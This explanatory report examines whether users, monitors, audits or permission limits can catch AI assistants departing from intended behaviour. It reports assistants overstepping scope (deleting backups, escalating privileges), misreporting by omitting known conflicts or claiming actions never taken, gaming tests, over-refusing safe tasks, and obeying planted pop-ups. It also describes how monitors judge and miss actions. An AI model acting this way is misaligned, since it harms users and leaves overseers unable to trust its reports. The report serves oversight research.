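# Can users detect when a deployed AI assistant has departed from intended behaviour?

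## What a user can see of an assistant's work, and what counts as a departure

An AI assistant is a language model joined to software that lets it act for a user, such as by sending email, buying tickets, and editing or deleting files. The user is the principal, the term economists and lawyers use for anyone who has a delegate, such as an employee, broker or lawyer, act for them. Because delegation saves time only if the principal stops watching, much of what an assistant does goes unobserved. The principal then has to judge whether the work went as intended from the evidence that the assistant's actions leave behind.

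### One task from start to finish

Suppose a user types "clear my inbox and book the trip". The model receives this sentence and a picture or description of the current state of the mail account, then proposes one action, such as opening the oldest unread message. Because the model produces only text, ordinary software around it, called the harness, carries out the action with a mouse click or a request to the mail service and returns the result to the model as new input. The model then proposes the next action, and the loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or given up, or reaches a limit on the number of steps. The user then receives a closing message stating that the inbox is clear and the flight is booked.

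*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) gave assistants booking tasks in which the assistant opens a webmail client, reads a colleague's request, follows a link to a booking site, fills in the form, confirms and replies. The median run took 11 or 12 steps. At each step the model received the text of its own earlier replies and actions, but only the current screenshot and the two before it, so an email from the start of the task was usually out of view by the time the model pressed the confirm button. An inbox of several hundred messages could take hundreds or thousands of such steps.

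### Four places to look

A user can check an assistant's work using four sources. The self-report is what the assistant says it did. The trace is the step-by-step account that the product displays. The log is the record that the harness or an outside service writes, whether or not the user sees it. The state of the outside world is what appears in the sent-mail folder, the trash, the airline's booking page or the bank statement.

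The model writes the self-report, and *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) warns that the work done is often not obvious from that final response. Ordinary software writes the log, so the log includes a deletion whether or not the model mentions it. But a log covers only the channel it is attached to. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to record everything that four coding assistants did, and needed a record of shell commands, each product's own event stream, and snapshots of the files before and after. The command record alone missed every file that an assistant read or edited through its internal tools. The outside world also provides an incomplete record. For example, a sent folder contains the message that went out but no trace of the private emails that the assistant read to write it.

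Users see only a small part of this without looking for it. By default, Anthropic's assistant Claude, when connected to a Gmail account, searches and reads mail without asking but requests approval before it sends a message or changes a label, according to Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you*. Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* adds that on business plans the account's owner decides whether members may switch those requests off. The user therefore sees the self-report and a series of approval prompts, each showing one step before the harness carries it out. The sent folder is easy to open but is in another program. A user who turns the prompts off sees only the self-report and whatever they look up.

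### Three standards of intended behaviour

A departure is behaviour that breaks the user's instruction, the user's reasonable unstated expectations, or the developer's published rules for the assistant. An assistant told to book a trip and empty an inbox breaks the instruction if it books the trip but ignores the inbox. If it empties the inbox and removes a letter from the mortgage lender along with the newsletters, it follows the instruction but breaks an unstated expectation.

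Whether an assistant has departed from intended behaviour depends mostly on expectations, because nobody writes them all down. Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, argue that a complete instruction would have to list every relevant constraint, rule and expectation, which is infeasible and defeats the purpose of asking in plain language. Unstated expectations can still be clear. Zhou and colleagues asked two people to judge a sample of the study's harmful bookings, and in 144 judgments neither was ever willing to carry out the booking as requested. Developers' rules typically take the form of usage policies, and Ding, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety*, count a breach of typical acceptable-use policies as one kind of harmful action.

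These standards can conflict. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2026) includes a task in which an assistant is told to fill in an international student's tax form so as to minimise the tax owed. An assistant that enters a citizenship and a disability the student never mentioned has followed the literal instruction, but it has broken an expectation that few students would think to state, and it would break any developer's rule against fraud. If the student explicitly asks for the false entries, an assistant that refuses follows the developer's rule but departs from the instruction, and the student may well call the refusal a malfunction. In such cases, we can't say whether the assistant behaved as intended without first deciding whose standard takes priority.

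An assistant that gives up because it cannot operate the airline's calendar has failed at the task, but this is not a departure because it has not acted against anybody's wishes. Jones and colleagues distinguish mistakes from departures by the goal behind the action. They count it as a mistake when a model presses Delete instead of Save because it misjudged the button's position, but as a departure when a model misreads a request and deliberately changes a security setting for a whole computer. They infer the goal from the model's written reasoning, which they concede is an imperfect guide to what drives the action. Zhou and colleagues have a cleaner test, which pairs every harmful task with a version in which one changed fact makes the same booking safe. If an assistant completes the safe version, incompetence is a poor explanation for the harmful booking. The distinction matters to the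 user because inability tends to leave a job visibly unfinished, whereas an assistant can finish a job and still have departed from intended behaviour.

### How departures come about

Many departures start when the assistant misreads the user's goal. In an example from Jones and colleagues, a user asks for a restricted account on a computer that people log into remotely, and the assistant turns on password logins for the entire machine. Their tool, AutoElicit, searches for such cases. One model rewords a harmless instruction, the assistant under test carries it out, and the first model uses the result to reword the instruction again, up to ten times. Other models reject any wording that requests the harm or that no real user would write. The researchers derived 361 starting points from 66 ordinary tasks. On tasks that had produced no harm in their original wording, the search produced harmful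 behaviour in Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, for up to 72.5% of the starting points in operating-system tasks and 60.8% in tasks that span several applications. A sample run on the larger Claude 4.5 Opus gave between 85% and 87%. Human reviewers confirmed 79.5% of the harmful verdicts they checked. These rates come from a deliberate search for wordings that lead to harm, so they don't measure how often users write one by accident.

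Several of the prompts that led assistants to overstep were vague requests to clean up. Qu and colleagues gave one such request to four coding products, in a folder with two junk files, two project files and an old backup that held the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four destroyed the backup. Across 500 scenarios, run with the permission gate disabled, the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action ranged from 0.2% to 27.7%, and the harness mattered more than the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 27.7% of runs inside Claude Code and in 1.1% inside OpenHands, a harness that asks before it continues. Stating the permitted scope also helped. In a smaller paired experiment, deleting the paragraph that did so raised the rate for one model in Claude Code from 0.0% to 17.1%, although the effect shrank to 2.6 percentage points when the researchers also varied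 other features of the tasks.

Stated limits work only while they remain in the text the model can see. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and in a long session emails and web pages fill it up. The harness then replaces the session with a summary and continues from it. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* compares this step, which engineers call compaction, to the lossy compression of a JPEG image. In real coding sessions, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), compaction dropped instructions about how to work and what to leave alone six times more often than descriptions of what to build.

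*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) describes one such loss. A user asks which emails to delete and adds "Don't act until I tell you to". The summary omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional mail and spam. When the user tells the assistant to continue, it deletes ten emails. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reported that Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, blamed the same mechanism when an assistant called OpenClaw deleted hundreds of her emails. *Governance Decay* (2026) distinguishes this from a slower effect, in which an old instruction remains in the context window but loses influence as the conversation grows. After compaction, the instruction may be missing from the context window even though the user can often still scroll up and read it in the chat.

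Hostile text can also cause departures. An assistant reads whatever a page or an email contains, and models do not reliably distinguish content from instructions, so anyone who controls the page can plant an instruction or a convincing fake. Ding and colleagues built 300 tasks with harmless user instructions, 50 of which involve a pop-up relevant to the task. In at least one of three runs, Claude 4.5 Sonnet clicked the option that meant trusting the pop-up on 94% of those 50 tasks, and Claude 4.5 Opus did so on 44%. Across all 300 tasks, which also include phishing pages and documents containing confidential credentials, Sonnet caused harm in 73.0%. Both models date from 2025.

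An assistant can also pursue a goal without regard to side effects when there is no attacker and no instruction has been lost. Shayegani and colleagues built BLIND-ACT, a benchmark of 90 tasks in which a sensible person would stop and think. In 30 of them, the context makes a harmless request harmful. For example, an assistant told to copy a text file into a comment on someone's post ends up posting the death threat that the file contains. Another 30 leave a gap in the instructions that the assistant fills by guessing. The last 30 set a contradictory or impossible goal, such as protecting confidential files by giving every user full access to them. On average, the nine models tested showed an intention to go ahead in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. The rate of intention ranged from 63.3% for Claude Opus 4 to 95.5% for DeepSeek-R1. In some runs, the model wrote that a step was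 unsafe and then justified it by saying that the user had asked for it. These results are from 2025 and cover models no newer than GPT-5, and the researchers refined the tasks in trial runs until they reliably produced the behaviour.

Newer measurements give mixed results. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports harmful side effects from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on long tasks, and describes assistants that tried to escalate their privileges when they met an obstacle, though they could have asked for help. Zhou and colleagues tested the most recent models on a subtler problem. In one case, a coworker asks the assistant to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The session page lists the hot tub at 40 °C, but the client record says that Mei is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C. No page states the conflict. General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, Qwen3.8-Max and Kimi-K3 made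 harmful bookings of this kind in 17.5% to 91.6% of runs, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned at length first. Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol did so in at most 3.6%.

Because of that caution, Claude Opus 5.5 completed only 78.4% of the safe twins, and GPT-6.1 Sol, at high reasoning effort, completed 24.2%. The tasks differ too much from those in BLIND-ACT for a direct comparison, but BLIND-ACT's average of 80.8% plainly describes the most careful current systems poorly.

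### Visible, silent and undetectable in a single case

Some departures are visible at once, such as when the assistant refuses a proper request or stops with half the inbox untouched. Others are silent, with no error message, failed check or other outward sign, although the user could find them by looking in the right place. For instance, the backup is missing from the folder, or the lender's letter is in the trash. Most of the harmful bookings that Zhou and colleagues recorded were silent. With reasoning switched off, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash made the harmful booking without telling the user about the problem in 76.7% of runs, and made the booking but mentioned the problem in 1.3%. A later build of the same model, with reasoning on, erred far less often, but in 81% to 87% of its harmful runs it wrote down the conflict before confirming the booking and then left it out of its report.

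Even a diligent user could miss these departures. The booking page shows a valid reservation for the right person, and the error is visible only to someone who compares the tub's temperature with the client's medical note.

Other departures can't be detected from any single case. For example, an assistant might pick a particular airline whenever two flights are close in price and convenience. Each ticket would be valid and each choice defensible. Only a comparison of many bookings, probably by many users, would reveal the preference.

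### Terms for measuring detection

The hit rate is the share of departures that a person or a monitor catches. A monitor is a separate system that reads an assistant's actions and flags or blocks some of them. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, the share of proper actions that the checker wrongly flags. A user who challenges every deletion will catch all the bad ones but may save no effort over clearing the inbox by hand. Research papers often call the hit rate "recall" and pair it with "precision", the share of alarms that are right. A human relabelled 50 runs from Qu and colleagues' experiment and found that their automatic checker had missed no departures, but about a quarter of its alarms were wrong.

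None of the benchmark percentages above gives the base rate, which is how often departures occur among all actions. AutoElicit searches for wordings that fail, BLIND-ACT tuned its tasks to provoke failure, and Ding and colleagues count a task as harmful after one bad run in three. All three count whole tasks, each of which contains many actions.

Detection delay is the time between a departure and someone noticing it. An approval prompt is meant to avoid this delay by showing the user the action before it happens. Without one, a user may not notice that the assistant deleted a lender's letter in March until the lender writes again in June.

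## Four answers to the question

An assistant can finish a job and report success even when it has departed from what the user wanted, so someone or something has to catch the departure. Researchers in human-computer interaction want to equip users to do this. Developers of monitors would use software instead. Legal scholars and consumer groups want the companies behind assistants to be held responsible for them, much as a brokerage is for its brokers. A fourth approach, from computer security, relies less on detection and restricts the assistant so that an unnoticed departure does little harm.

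### Show users the work

*Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that only the user knows what the user wanted. The person who delegates a task defines it, grants the authority to carry it out and bears the consequences, so the paper treats that person as the "first-party evaluator of agent conduct". An assistant can pass all its developer's tests and still fail the user, because the tests measure performance on a fixed task and the user also cares how the assistant went about it. Mittal and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, cite earlier research on ordinary users as auditors of algorithms, whose knowledge of the setting can help them spot faults that a centralised audit may miss.

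Users also work out what they want as they go. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched people use Magentic-UI, an assistant that browses the web and displays its steps. One task was to calculate a family's savings from buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ticket prices varied by day, and of the three participants who noticed, one wanted to use the average price, one the highest price and one the weekend price. No outside checker could have marked the answer right or wrong before they chose. In a separate task, one of these three asked for every tuna appetiser on a recipe site, saw that the list was one short, and decided that five was enough. The researchers, from Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, conclude from cases like these that user review is "likely to remain a critical practice even as models improve".

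An assistant also has to guess facts about the user. Magentic-UI assumed that the family lived in Washington State when it used a children's museum's website, which listed all its prices on one page. It assumed that they lived elsewhere when it used the aquarium's website, where claiming residency meant ticking a box. The family could quickly correct either guess if the display showed it.

On this view, the main obstacle to detecting errors is how the assistant's work is displayed. A trace that lists every step hides the error among the details, and a summary may leave it out. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues propose a short list of the requirements the result must meet and the assumptions the assistant made, with a link from each item to the relevant screenshot. They would also show what the assistant did not do, such as sources it never opened and information it looked for but didn't find.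 Asking the user about every small choice would be a burden, so designers need to set a threshold for interruptions and put choices below it on the list. A user who disagrees with an assumption could change it and have the assistant continue from that step.

Neither group of researchers claims that today's products achieve this. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues write that current traces create "an illusion of accountability", and Mittal and colleagues say users are poorly placed to detect the failures they have to deal with. Both groups therefore look for ways to make an assistant's work easier to oversee without constant supervision.

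### Let software do the watching

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, was built to ask for approval before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* argues that after enough prompts, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, a problem the company calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds that the prompts require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day, often in the middle of other work, and that users approve nearly all of them. Many users write rules that approve whole classes of commands in advance, or turn the prompts off, and without a monitor those commands would run unchecked.

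Anthropic's remedy is a separate model that judges risky actions before the harness carries them out. The model can apply the same criteria to the five-hundredth action as to the first. A person reading a trace takes in the assistant's explanations along with the facts, but Anthropic removes the assistant's messages from the model's input so that it will "judge what the agent did, not what the agent said".

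This design also addresses the claim that only the user knows what the user wanted. The monitor reads the user's messages and is instructed to treat anything the assistant chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Under that rule, a request to clean up old branches (parallel versions of a codebase) does not authorise deleting them in bulk. When the monitor blocks an action, the assistant looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the decision returns to the user. Users therefore make fewer decisions, and they make them after the monitor has flagged possible problems.

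Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026) reach a similar position in *CURA*, arguing that oversight "cannot rely on the monitored agent recognizing and reporting its own failure". They found no evidence of deception, and their argument doesn't depend on it. An assistant that hasn't noticed a failure won't mention it in its closing message. CURA therefore monitors the assistant from outside for signs of trouble, such as repeated actions and unusually long effort, and raises an alarm while the assistant is still working. It looks for failed tasks in general, which include simple mistakes as well as departures from intended behaviour.

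Anthropic asks readers to judge a monitor against what users actually do, and says that a monitor "doesn't need to be flawless to be valuable". It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. The company also has a commercial interest in that judgment, since it advertises longer uninterrupted runs as a benefit of the feature. In August 2026 it made automatic decisions the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans.

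### Hold companies to a delegate's duties

People have long delegated work to brokers, lawyers and employees they couldn't watch, and the law imposes duties on these delegates. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) applies this law and the economics of delegation to AI assistants. He imagines a user who tells an assistant to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. This instruction leaves open whether the assistant may use any website, whether and how often it must report back or ask for consent, whether it may pass work to other assistants, and who is liable if someone is harmed. These questions concern what the user is entitled to expect, so better displays and monitors can't settle them.

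Loyalty matters most when users have no sign that the assistant has acted against their interests. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The assistant finds it for $425 and for $450, and buys the more expensive one because the company that runs the assistant has a deal with the seller. The user receives the right item within budget and may never learn of the lower offer. A human delegate who did this would breach the duty of loyalty.

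Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, think that requiring the company to disclose the deal has value but is not enough. Disclosure works only for consumers who have the time, attention and skill to assess it and an alternative if they dislike the terms, and an assistant's user may never see the options it rejected. They would place a duty of loyalty on the companies that train the model and offer the assistant, especially in fields such as finance and health care. Those companies would have to act in the user's best interests within the delegated task, free from undisclosed conflicts of interest. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* describes a joint project with Consumer Reports that tries to build the same loyalty into products. Consumer Reports' *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* says that such an assistant would behave in expected and explainable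 ways and resist hidden kickbacks.

Enforcing a duty requires evidence, and in *Visibility into AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2024) consider three ways to provide it: identifiers that show which assistant took part in a transaction, real-time monitoring, and activity logs. They also weigh how collecting so much data would affect privacy and the concentration of power. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh, who studied coding assistants in a biology laboratory, call for access to records after an incident and for independent review. They warn that without these, users become "liability sponges" who absorb the blame for failures that others shaped.

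This approach is attractive because it can work even if the user notices nothing. An auditor with access to thousands of purchases could find a pattern that no buyer could see in one receipt. But Kolt doesn't think the old tools will transfer unchanged. Incentives, monitoring and enforcement may work poorly on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at a speed and scale no human delegate could match. He therefore argues for new technical and legal infrastructure.

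### Limit what can go wrong

Least privilege is an old rule in computer security that a program should have only the access its job requires. Applied to assistants, it can limit the harm done before a user notices a departure. The harness can delete a folder in a second, and the user may read about it an hour later, so even a user who detects every departure may do so only after the harm has happened. Passi and Singh, who mainly argue that companies and users should share responsibility, observe that a pause button doesn't help a user who can't tell what the assistant has done or when to stop it.

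A limit also works even if nobody judges the action correctly. For the inbox task, the user might let the assistant move messages to the trash but not empty it, and give it a payment card with a low cap. The mortgage lender's letter then survives whether the assistant misread the request, lost an instruction in compaction or obeyed text planted in an email. Anthropic similarly says of its monitor that blocking the action is the right defence whether the cause is overeagerness, an honest mistake, a planted instruction or a model with a goal of its own. Unlike a missing permission, however, a monitor can block an action only if it detects the danger.

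Where the task does require access, designers can make the actions reversible, so that a user who notices an unwanted change days later can still undo it easily and loses little. Anthropic lets Claude Code edit files inside a project folder without a check by the monitor, because users can review those edits through version control, software that keeps earlier versions of each file. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a system that responds to an alarm by returning the assistant to a saved checkpoint before the assistant delivers its answer.

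There is also an argument for setting limits early, because they will be harder to add once companies have built businesses that depend on not having them. Genasci Smith and colleagues recall that the first iPhone and Android systems left user data largely unprotected from app developers. Apple and Google restricted what apps could reach only after several years, a series of privacy scandals and action by the US Federal Trade Commission. Assistants now connect to other services through shared protocols, and the most widely used of them make authorisation optional.

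Limiting what an assistant can do makes it less convenient. Anthropic calls running an assistant in an isolated environment "safe but high-maintenance", since the user must configure each new capability and anything that needs network access breaks the isolation. Limits also rule out some tasks, such as booking a trip when the assistant cannot spend money. Supporters of limits can answer that users face these inconveniences before the work begins, when a bad decision is still easy to correct.

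### How the answers fit together

These approaches are mostly compatible, and several of their advocates combine them. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a second program could track the user's requirements while the assistant works. Chan and colleagues include monitoring among their measures for visibility. *Outcome Monitors* (2026) describes software that checks whether each tool did what it should. If a tool did not, the software offers the assistant ways to recover, but it does not restrict what the assistant may do.

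One inbox could have all four protections. The mail service would not allow emails to be permanently deleted. A monitor would block any attempt to forward the whole archive to a stranger. The assistant's closing message would list its assumption that anything from a bank is junk. The company would keep a log and be accountable for any undisclosed commission on the flight.

Passi and Singh disagree with Anthropic about how much to interrupt the user. They want deliberate points of friction at which people can inspect, redirect or stop the work. Anthropic wants to remove most interruptions, on the grounds that users have stopped reading them. Both could be right if designers kept a few well-chosen interruptions, but they would have different parties decide which ones to keep.

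Better displays raise a similar problem about who is responsible for losses. If users can inspect everything, a company can say that they could have caught the error. Advocates of better displays don't ask for that result, but Passi and Singh fear it.

### Where the answers conflict

The right mixture depends on seven questions of fact. The most basic is whether people notice departures in work they are checking, because a better display would help little if they don't. Anthropic's account of users clicking through prompts suggests that they often don't. But *When Errors Become Narratives* (2026), which analyses eight weeks of failures in a working AI system, reports that the best detector there was a person reading the output. The two accounts may be compatible, since approving a command in the middle of other work is a different job from reading a finished product.

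A related dispute is whether showing users an assistant's process helps them find errors or only makes them feel surer. According to Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people tend to trust a wrong answer when the process looks sensible, but feel lost when they see only the results. If no design solves both problems, users could still judge whether they like the outcome, but they would be poor judges of how the assistant reached it.

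Displays, monitors and audits all depend on accurate records. In the interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested, the checklist marked a requirement as met whenever the trace indicated that it was, even if the trace was wrong, so a clear display can still repeat the assistant's error. Designers of monitors disagree about how much of the assistant's writing to use. Anthropic's monitor never receives any of it, whereas Kumar and colleagues search the assistant's written reasoning for phrases such as "going in circles". An auditor investigating the $450 purchase would need a record of the offers that the assistant turned down.

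Monitors may not be accurate. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that a monitor built from a language model has the same weaknesses as the assistant it watches, so the monitor may itself need a monitor, and so on. It adds that any threshold for intervening trades off false alarms against missed departures. Kumar and colleagues' guarantee covers only false alarms. Anthropic examined departures that its monitor had let through and found that the monitor had usually detected the danger but wrongly classified the user as having consented. Researchers who favour human review expect software to make this kind of mistake about what users want.

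An accurate monitor might still serve interests other than the user's. Anthropic designed its monitor to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own systems. Such a monitor is unlikely to block a purchase that the user requested, at a price within the user's budget. A company that earns a commission on the more expensive item has little reason to build one that would. Better displays and tighter permissions don't remove this conflict of interest, which is the strongest reason for outside audits.

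The legal approach depends on how far the comparison with human delegates holds. Unlike a broker, an assistant has no licence, income or reputation to lose, so the threat of liability has to work on the company. But a harness can record every action that passes through it, which few employers could do with an employee. A delegate's duties are also hard to turn into something a developer can test. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* tries to do this with 47 scenarios, and reports a tension between the duty to carry out the task and the duty to stay within its scope. For example, an assistant that deletes more than the user listed may carry out the task but exceed its scope.

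The case for limits depends on detection usually coming too late. If most harm is quick and permanent, only a permission limit or a check before the action can prevent it. If users can undo most harm within days or weeks, slower methods such as reading the sent folder or auditing the logs keep much of their value. Delay matters less for liability, because a court can award compensation long after the event. Limits also miss some departures that only slow detection can catch. For example, an assistant with a hidden preference for one airline can stay within every spending cap and permission its user sets.

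## Do people notice departures in work they are checking?

Psychologists studied this question long before AI assistants existed. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge described how, when a machine takes over the routine work, the person in charge becomes its supervisor and loses the practice needed to step in when it fails. Researchers in the 1990s found that people watch a machine less closely when it is reliable, which they called complacency. They found that the supervisor of a highly automated system can lose track of what it is doing. People may also accept a machine's recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves.

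An AI assistant seems likely to make this worse, because its work looks finished whether or not it is right. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Looks Fine to Me* by planting errors in an assistant's work and recording what people did to check it.

### Code that passes its checks

The 36 participants were aged 19 to 35 and knew at least the basics of programming in Python. Each completed six short tasks, in two rounds of three, with an assistant that wrote code straight into their file. A written brief listed everything the code had to do. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the assistant. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality.

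In each round, the assistant's code was correct in one task. In another, it contained an obvious error that made the checks fail, and a comment pointed to the problem. In the remaining task, it contained an error that passed the checks, which the researchers call a silent defect. To the person checking, this planted error looks just like a silent departure, though it doesn't show that the assistant has disregarded anyone's wishes.

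Participants fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects that had a usable result. The researchers coded each attempt by how far the participant got in checking.

| Stage reached | Both rounds (71 tasks) | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the required checks | 65 | 33 | 32 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 | 15 | 20 |
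| Recognised the error | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Fixed it after going through these stages | 26 | 9 | 17 |
| Fixed it by any route | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Nearly everyone did some checking. In six of the 43 failures, the participant relied on the required checks alone. In another 23, the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the example from the brief or asking the assistant to "check" the code without saying what to look for. Together, these 29 cases make up two-thirds of the failures. In five more, participants tested for a plausible risk, but the wrong one.

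In the other nine failures, the participant had already produced evidence of the error. In five of these tasks, the output on screen exposed the error but the participant didn't see what it meant. In the other four, the participant recognised the error but failed to repair it. Those four should count as hits, since noticing matters more here than programming skill. Adding them and two errors that participants fixed by another route brings the total to 32 of 71 errors noticed, a hit rate of 45%.

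### The refund that a generic check misses

In one task, the code had to add up what each member of a club owed from a list of approved charges, refunds and cancellations. The planted error was to ignore refunds, as if they were cancellations. For a member with an approved charge of $50 and a refund of $50, the faulty code returns $50 instead of $0.

If approved charges come to *A* and refunds to *R*, the correct total is *A* − *R*, but the faulty code returns *A*. The two totals are the same for any member who has never had a refund, so rerunning an example without a refund will never reveal the error. A participant who has read the brief might sensibly test an approved charge of $50 with a cancelled charge of $30, but the correct and faulty code both return $50 in that case. To find the error, the participant has to test a case with a refund and know what the total should be, or read the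 line of code that handles refunds.

This was the easiest of the six errors, and participants caught it in nine of 12 tasks. The hardest was in code that merges overlapping classes in the same room. The code also merged back-to-back classes, so a class from 9 to 10 and another from 10 to 11 became one class from 9 to 11. Only a test in which one class starts exactly when another ends would reveal this, and one participant in 12 caught it. The overall figure of 39% is an average over six errors whose detection rates ranged from 8% to 75%, so a different six could have given a very different figure.

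Professional programmers use similar shortcuts. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that some developers treat test results as guarantees that an assistant's code is correct. Similarly, a user who asked for a clean inbox may check only that it is empty, which it will be whether the assistant moved the mortgage lender's letter to a folder or to the trash.

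### Confidence is a poor warning

People who missed a silent defect rarely suspected it. After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that their solution met every requirement. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they answered 4 or 5. In the first round, average confidence was 4.30 for the errors they fixed and 4.12 for the ones they didn't. Across the six tasks, average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50, even though the catch rate varied ninefold.

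Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat more informative. These averaged 4.14 when they caught the error and 3.49 when they missed it. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated themselves nearly a point more thorough on the one they caught. They also took longer, averaging 10.8 minutes for a caught error and 5.8 for a missed one. But these figures don't prove that slower checking finds more errors. Anyone who found an error then had to repair it, which took time, and finding it may well have made them feel thorough.

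Software would have trouble spotting an inattentive user. Participants wore smart glasses that tracked their gaze and a watch that recorded their heart rate, but neither measure reliably predicted who would catch the error. The best behavioural clue was time spent not typing. When participants fixed the error, they spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% when they missed it.

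Knowledge of the subject helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI assistants made no detectable difference. These results suggest that users may not learn to supervise assistants simply by using them, and that people will have the most trouble checking tasks they delegate because they can't do them.

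### What puts people on their guard

Participants fixed 51.4% of silent defects in the second round, up from 27.8% in the first. About the same share of participants did extra checking in both rounds (92% in the first and 91% in the second), but in the second round more of their checks tested the requirements, and they understood the results better.

Between the rounds, the researchers had shown participants how their first three solutions had turned out. One participant, who had expected all three to pass, learned that one had failed and began to suspect a trap. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that practice with the tasks may also explain some of the improvement. Ordinary users don't get this kind of feedback, so the first-round figure is probably the better guide to how people check an assistant's work.

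A visible failure may also make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task with an obvious error, but one of 11 when a correct task came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty. But the second group contained only six people, and the researchers describe the result as suggestive rather than conclusive.

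If the effect is real, it matters a great deal outside the laboratory. Two of every three tasks in this experiment contained an error. A good assistant makes far fewer errors, so most of its silent departures will follow a run of successes, which is when these participants did worst. The researchers also interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One described checking the system's work at first, then stopping once it had proved reliable. Another said that a citation to a non-existent article "snapped me out of it".

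Relaxing in this way can be reasonable. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners said that how closely they monitor an assistant depends on how risky the task feels, how much they trust the assistant, and how much time and energy they have. But a silent departure changes none of these, so the user has no reason to think that this is the task to check.

### Failures that users report

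Researchers chose the errors in that experiment, so it can't show which failures people encounter in practice. Mittal and colleagues looked for those failures in 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities about AI, written between January 2025 and June 2026. Using a language model, they found 4,367 posts in which someone described an assistant mishandling a delegated task. They identified 6,623 separate failures in these posts and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups.

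In the largest group, 29.0% of the failures, the assistant runs on without progress, wastes money or stops too early. In another 26.8%, it ignores instructions or abandons an agreed plan. Misrepresentation, such as reporting an action that never happened, accounts for 17.3%, and misjudging the limits of the assistant's authority accounts for 15.7%. The rest are social failures such as flattery (6.8%), exposure of private information (2.5%), and passing a test while defeating its purpose (1.9%).

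These shares describe complaints, and people can only complain about what they notice. Users readily notice and complain about an assistant stuck in a loop, but one that quietly bought the more expensive of two identical items would produce no post. The posts therefore can't be used to calculate what fraction of failures users notice, because nobody knows how many went unnoticed. Mittal and colleagues don't claim otherwise, and use the posts only to find out what kinds of failure exist.

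Even documented cases of undetected failure are biased towards failures that someone eventually found. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) lists undetected failures as a separate category. Its example comes from Lovable, a service that builds apps from a description. Lovable's assistant wrote access-control code that let in people it should have kept out, and the fault reached more than 170 apps before anyone noticed.

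Mittal and colleagues then surveyed 73 people who used assistants often, 45% of them in software engineering. Each read short scenarios illustrating five of the 23 categories and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. People tended to expect more serious failures to be harder to notice. The rank correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61, where −1 would mean that the two orderings were exactly reversed. Respondents rated bypassing a security control and taking a drastic step without asking as both serious and hard to notice.

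That correlation is weak evidence that the worst departures are the hardest to notice, though it is good evidence of what experienced users fear. Participants read a description of what had gone wrong and guessed whether they would have noticed it, but nobody measured whether they did. The same people also gave both ratings, and they may have rated some failures as serious because those failures would be hard to see.

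People who said they had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't but thought it plausible. They may have learned what to look for. But the experienced group includes only people who noticed the failure at least once, because anyone who had missed it every time would have said they had never experienced it. Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of private information reported having experienced it, and for the same reason, we can't tell whether it is rare or often goes unnoticed.

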